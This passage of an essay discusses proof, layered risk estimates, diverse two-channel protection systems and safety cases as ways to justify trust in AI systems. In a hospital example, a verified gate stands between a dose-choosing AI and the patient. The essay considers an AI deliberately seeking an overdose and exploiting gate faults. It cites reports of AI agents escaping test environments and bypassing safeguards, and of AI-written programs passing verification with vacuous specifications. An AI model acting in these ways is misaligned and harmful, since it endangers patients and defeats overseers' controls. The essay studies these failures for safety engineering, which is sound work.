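In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

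Suppose that a wrong world model leads to an overdose on the ward one time in 1,000. The 5% doubt then contributes a risk of one in 20,000, which is 50,000 times the proved bound. The figure of one in 1,000 has to come from experience with similar pumps or from somebody's judgement, because the proof doesn't cover what happens when its assumptions fail.

Ord and colleagues argue that an argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory, or in its calculations. Calculation errors are common. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. For risk assessments, Ord and colleagues think one error per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess. A formal proof is very good at removing calculation errors but does little about a wrong theory or model.

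Ord and colleagues argue that even if no single argument can be certain, a second, independent one reduces the doubt. If one argument for the ward's safety has a 5% chance of being flawed and an independent one has a 10% chance, the chance that both are flawed is 0.5%. This is a good reason to combine a proof with a clinical trial instead of choosing between them, although people rarely know that two arguments are completely independent.

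The sum gives no reason to prefer testing to proof. A trial raises its own doubts, such as whether the trial patients resemble the real ones, and these would outweigh a claim of one in a billion just as easily. A proof can remove an entry from the table. If the engineers had thought there was a 10% chance of a dangerous fault in the program, the total without the proof would have been about 16%.

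### A tested system and a simpler one

Engineers can sometimes do better than add up their doubts. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses designs in which a complex system and a much simpler one can each prevent an accident. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England inspired the analysis. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it needs to shut down the reactor). A second system, with simple wiring and no software, could also shut the reactor down.

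Multiplying the failure rates of two complex systems is a mistake, since both may fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Rushby found a product that is safe to use. Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the chance that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is any demand at all on which it would fail. Then

chance that both fail on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

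Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. The probabilities of these two conditions, p_A and p_B, can be multiplied because imperfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once p_A and p_B are known, learning that a demand is hard gives no information about whether the simple system has a fault.

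In practice nobody knows these two numbers exactly, and a mistake could affect both systems, such as a wrong idea of when the reactor should shut down. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for such shared problems, and the limit becomes roughly

C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. They consider it plausible for a well-designed system to have C = 1/100,000, P_A = 1/1,000 and P_B = 1/100. The product is also 1/100,000, so the limit is 2 in 100,000, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Testing alone would need 150,000 demands without a failure to support that figure. Here the complex system needs only about 3,000, and the simple one needs good evidence that it is probably perfect. A formal proof can be part of that evidence, along with testing and inspection. But Littlewood and Rushby distinguish a perfect system from one with a valid proof, because the specification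 might be wrong.

Making each system more reliable soon stops helping. If P_A and P_B were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the limit would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. A shared problem can also defeat a backup. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because a faulty computer's commands weren't reaching the fuel pumps. Another device measured the fuel independently and could raise an alarm, but the plane's warning computer ignored that alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, so a proof that the device measured fuel correctly would not have helped.

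This result fits a design that puts a verified gate between an AI and the world, with the AI as the complex system and the gate as the simple one. If the AI makes a dangerous request once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the gate is imperfect, the figures are the same as before. But if the AI is *trying* to cause an overdose, P_A is close to 1 and the limit rises to C + P_B, or about 1%. The AI's good record no longer lowers the limit, which now depends almost entirely on the gate. If the gate has a fault, a clever AI can also exploit it repeatedly.

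A narrow version of the claim that trust requires proof is most plausible here. A gate that usually works isn't good enough against an adversary, and proof is the best-known way to show that software has no faults of a given kind. But the simple system at Sizewell B shows that engineers can sometimes have high confidence in a device without a formal proof if the device is simple enough.

### Safety cases for AI

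Safety cases are the usual way to combine such different kinds of evidence. According to Feakins and colleagues, they were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI developers took an interest much later. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed four categories of argument, the first being that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could use safety cases to decide whether to release a system, and that regulators could use them to check that it meets safety requirements.

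AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published outlines, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

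Arguments from inability, which hold that a system is safe because it can't do serious harm, have become harder to make. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Developers will increasingly have to argue instead that a capable system is under control, and a proof can contribute more to that argument than to one from inability.

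For the AI that chooses doses, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to use on one ward for six months. The hospital could support this with four smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The gate never passes on a command for more than 10 units. A proof can establish this.
- The motor delivers what the program commands. Technicians can measure that.
- The AI chooses sensible doses below the limit, which calls for a clinical trial.
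- The nurses know when to overrule it, which somebody has to observe on the ward.

The last claim is easy to forget. Under Tate's definition, a system is trustworthy only if the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that suddenly needs its bored passenger to take over does not meet this definition, however good its software is. A proof about the gate settles one of the four claims almost completely, and its assumptions show what the rest of the case has to cover.

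The most serious criticism of safety cases is that they can rationalise a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to come after development, when a company wants to release a system and argues that it is safe because nobody has found a problem. Safety engineers call the worst result "paper safety", a document written to be approved. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for arguments that a model is safe when they should be collecting evidence.

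Developers also make many choices before they write anything down. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that they decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

Proofs partly resist this sort of pressure, because a sound checker rejects any purported proof of a false statement, whatever a manager wants. But a manager can still ask for an easier theorem, or enter 0.1% in the table where an honest engineer would have entered 5%.

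Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the safety case before they build a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Developers could then use the case to change the design, for instance by altering the training so that the model learns less about biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues also suggest a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that bodies such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. Those rejections are a reason for caution, but if the company that will profit from a system writes its safety case, it seems sensible to have somebody else argue the opposite.

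### What would a strict proof rule do?

If a regulator banned every AI system without a proof that it was safe and did its job, the breast-screening AI would be illegal, because nobody can write a formal specification of which images show cancer. In the trial, it saved staff a lot of work without reducing the number of cancers they found. Banning it would do harm, even though no one would report that harm as an accident. Littlewood and Rushby similarly argue that a reactor's protection system can fail by shutting down a healthy reactor as well as by letting a faulty one run, and that a risk assessment should count both.

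The regulator could avoid this by accepting a proof of any property. The maker might then prove only that the AI always answers within a second, and display a certificate. This could happen without bad faith, because people prove what is easy to prove. AI-written programs have already passed verification with specifications that didn't constrain their output. Accepting any proof could even make systems less safe, if companies moved money from clinical trials to unnecessary proofs.

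No rule could require a proof of everything, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true. At some point the regulator has to accept a proof checker for reasons other than a proof.

A rule works better if the regulator chooses the property first and demands a proof only where people can state what they want. For example, they can state that a DNA synthesizer must refuse every order that matches a list of known pathogens.
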